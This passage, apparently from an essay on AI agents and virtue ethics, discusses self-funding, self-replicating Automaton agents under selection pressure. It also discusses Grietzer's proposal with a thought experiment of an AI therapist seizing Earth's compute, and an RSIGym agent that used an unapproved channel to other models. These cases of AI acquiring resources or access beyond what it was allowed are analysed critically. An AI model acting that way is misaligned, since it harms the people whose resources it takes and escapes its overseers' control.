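Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source project, removes the division. On its first run, the program creates a cryptocurrency wallet and begins to follow an instruction from its creator. It must then earn the money for its own compute. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper language model and drops nonessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero.

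Suppose an automaton has $20, spends $5 a day and earns $3. It has

$$\frac{20}{5 - 3} = 10$$

days left. If a cheaper model reduces its spending to $2 but also its earnings to $1, it has twenty. In either case it must find more income or stop. Unlike a performer with a generous allotment, an automaton never has enough for long unless its income covers its costs.

Acquisition also continues after an automaton succeeds, because it starts a copy of itself, puts money in the copy's wallet and lets it run. Conway Research leaves the survival of each line of copies to selection. Lines that earn more can pay for more copies, so over time the population may become better at acquiring money even if no single automaton values money for its own sake.

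The designers gave each automaton three laws that it cannot edit. The first forbids harm, theft and deception, and takes priority over the automaton's own survival. The second allows it to earn money only through honest work that others pay for voluntarily. But an automaton can rewrite much of its own code, and selection could favour lineages that interpret "honest work" loosely. The project's documentation describes a design and gives no results, so we can't tell whether automatons obey the laws when they are nearly out of money, or whether any of them earns enough to support itself.

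### The therapist on Mars

Grietzer would rely less on rules in a case like this. Many people suspect that a sufficiently advanced AI could find ways around rules such as "never lie". Grietzer wants agents that care about honesty and kindness and promote them by honest and kind means.

The test case is an AI marriage therapist on Mars that treats its couple as a good therapist should, but harvests Earth for compute to become a better therapist for them. The standards of couples' therapy don't cover people on another planet. Giving the AI the job of supporting the flourishing of humanity as a whole would bring everyone into its care, but Grietzer doubts that so abstract a job is still a practice. The proposed answer is that virtues must govern how agents do all work, including support work. An agent should gather resources "carefully, kindly, respectfully, accountably, peacefully, honestly,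 sensitively".

Respect for others does supply one limit. A therapist that respected the people on Earth would ask before using their compute, and they would refuse. With the same respect, the agent in RSIGym that found a free channel to other models would have asked whether it was allowed to use it. This limit applies even where the institution has overlooked a loophole, and it stays with the agent from one job to the next.

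The limit stops working when the owners agree, and AI developers get most of their compute through voluntary contracts. The therapist might raise money honestly, buy compute on Earth at the market price, and keep buying until other people could hardly afford any. Kindness would make the therapist think about those people, but it wouldn't determine how much compute one marriage deserves. Grietzer asks how to allocate scarce resources among practices, and two kind and honest people could follow the advice and arrive at very different budgets.

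Grietzer's decision rule doesn't settle the matter, because its result depends on how much behaviour counts as one act. Under the invented scores used earlier, the present act can earn up to 10 points and later acts up to 3. Suppose an ordinary day of therapy scores 8 for kindness and 1 for its later effects, a total of 9. A day spent seizing Earth's compute scores 0 and 3, so the therapist refuses. But if the act is a whole year's work, in which the seizure takes one day, the average for the year is

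$$\frac{364 \times 8 + 0}{365} \approx 7.98,$$

and with the 3 points for later effects the total is nearly 11. The therapist now seizes the compute.

A sensible rater wouldn't let a year of kindness offset one monstrous day, but the billionaire's offer seems to need judging over the whole year. The rule would reject an afternoon of long division judged alone, because it is poor mathematics, even though it would barely interrupt a year's research and would bring in $100 billion. Most people would want Lurie to accept the offer and the therapist to leave Earth alone, but a rater can get both answers from the rule only by already knowing which compromises are harmless.

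Competition is a further difficulty. Another of Grietzer's conditions on training is that an agent must always be able to become more effective without becoming less virtuous. In Grietzer's example, the most effective engineering managers may be ruthless, but a nice manager can keep improving because many effective methods are also nice. The same is presumably true of fundraising. But a fundraiser who improves honestly can still lose a grant to one who lies well, and an institution that judges its fundraisers only by what they bring in will keep the one who lies.
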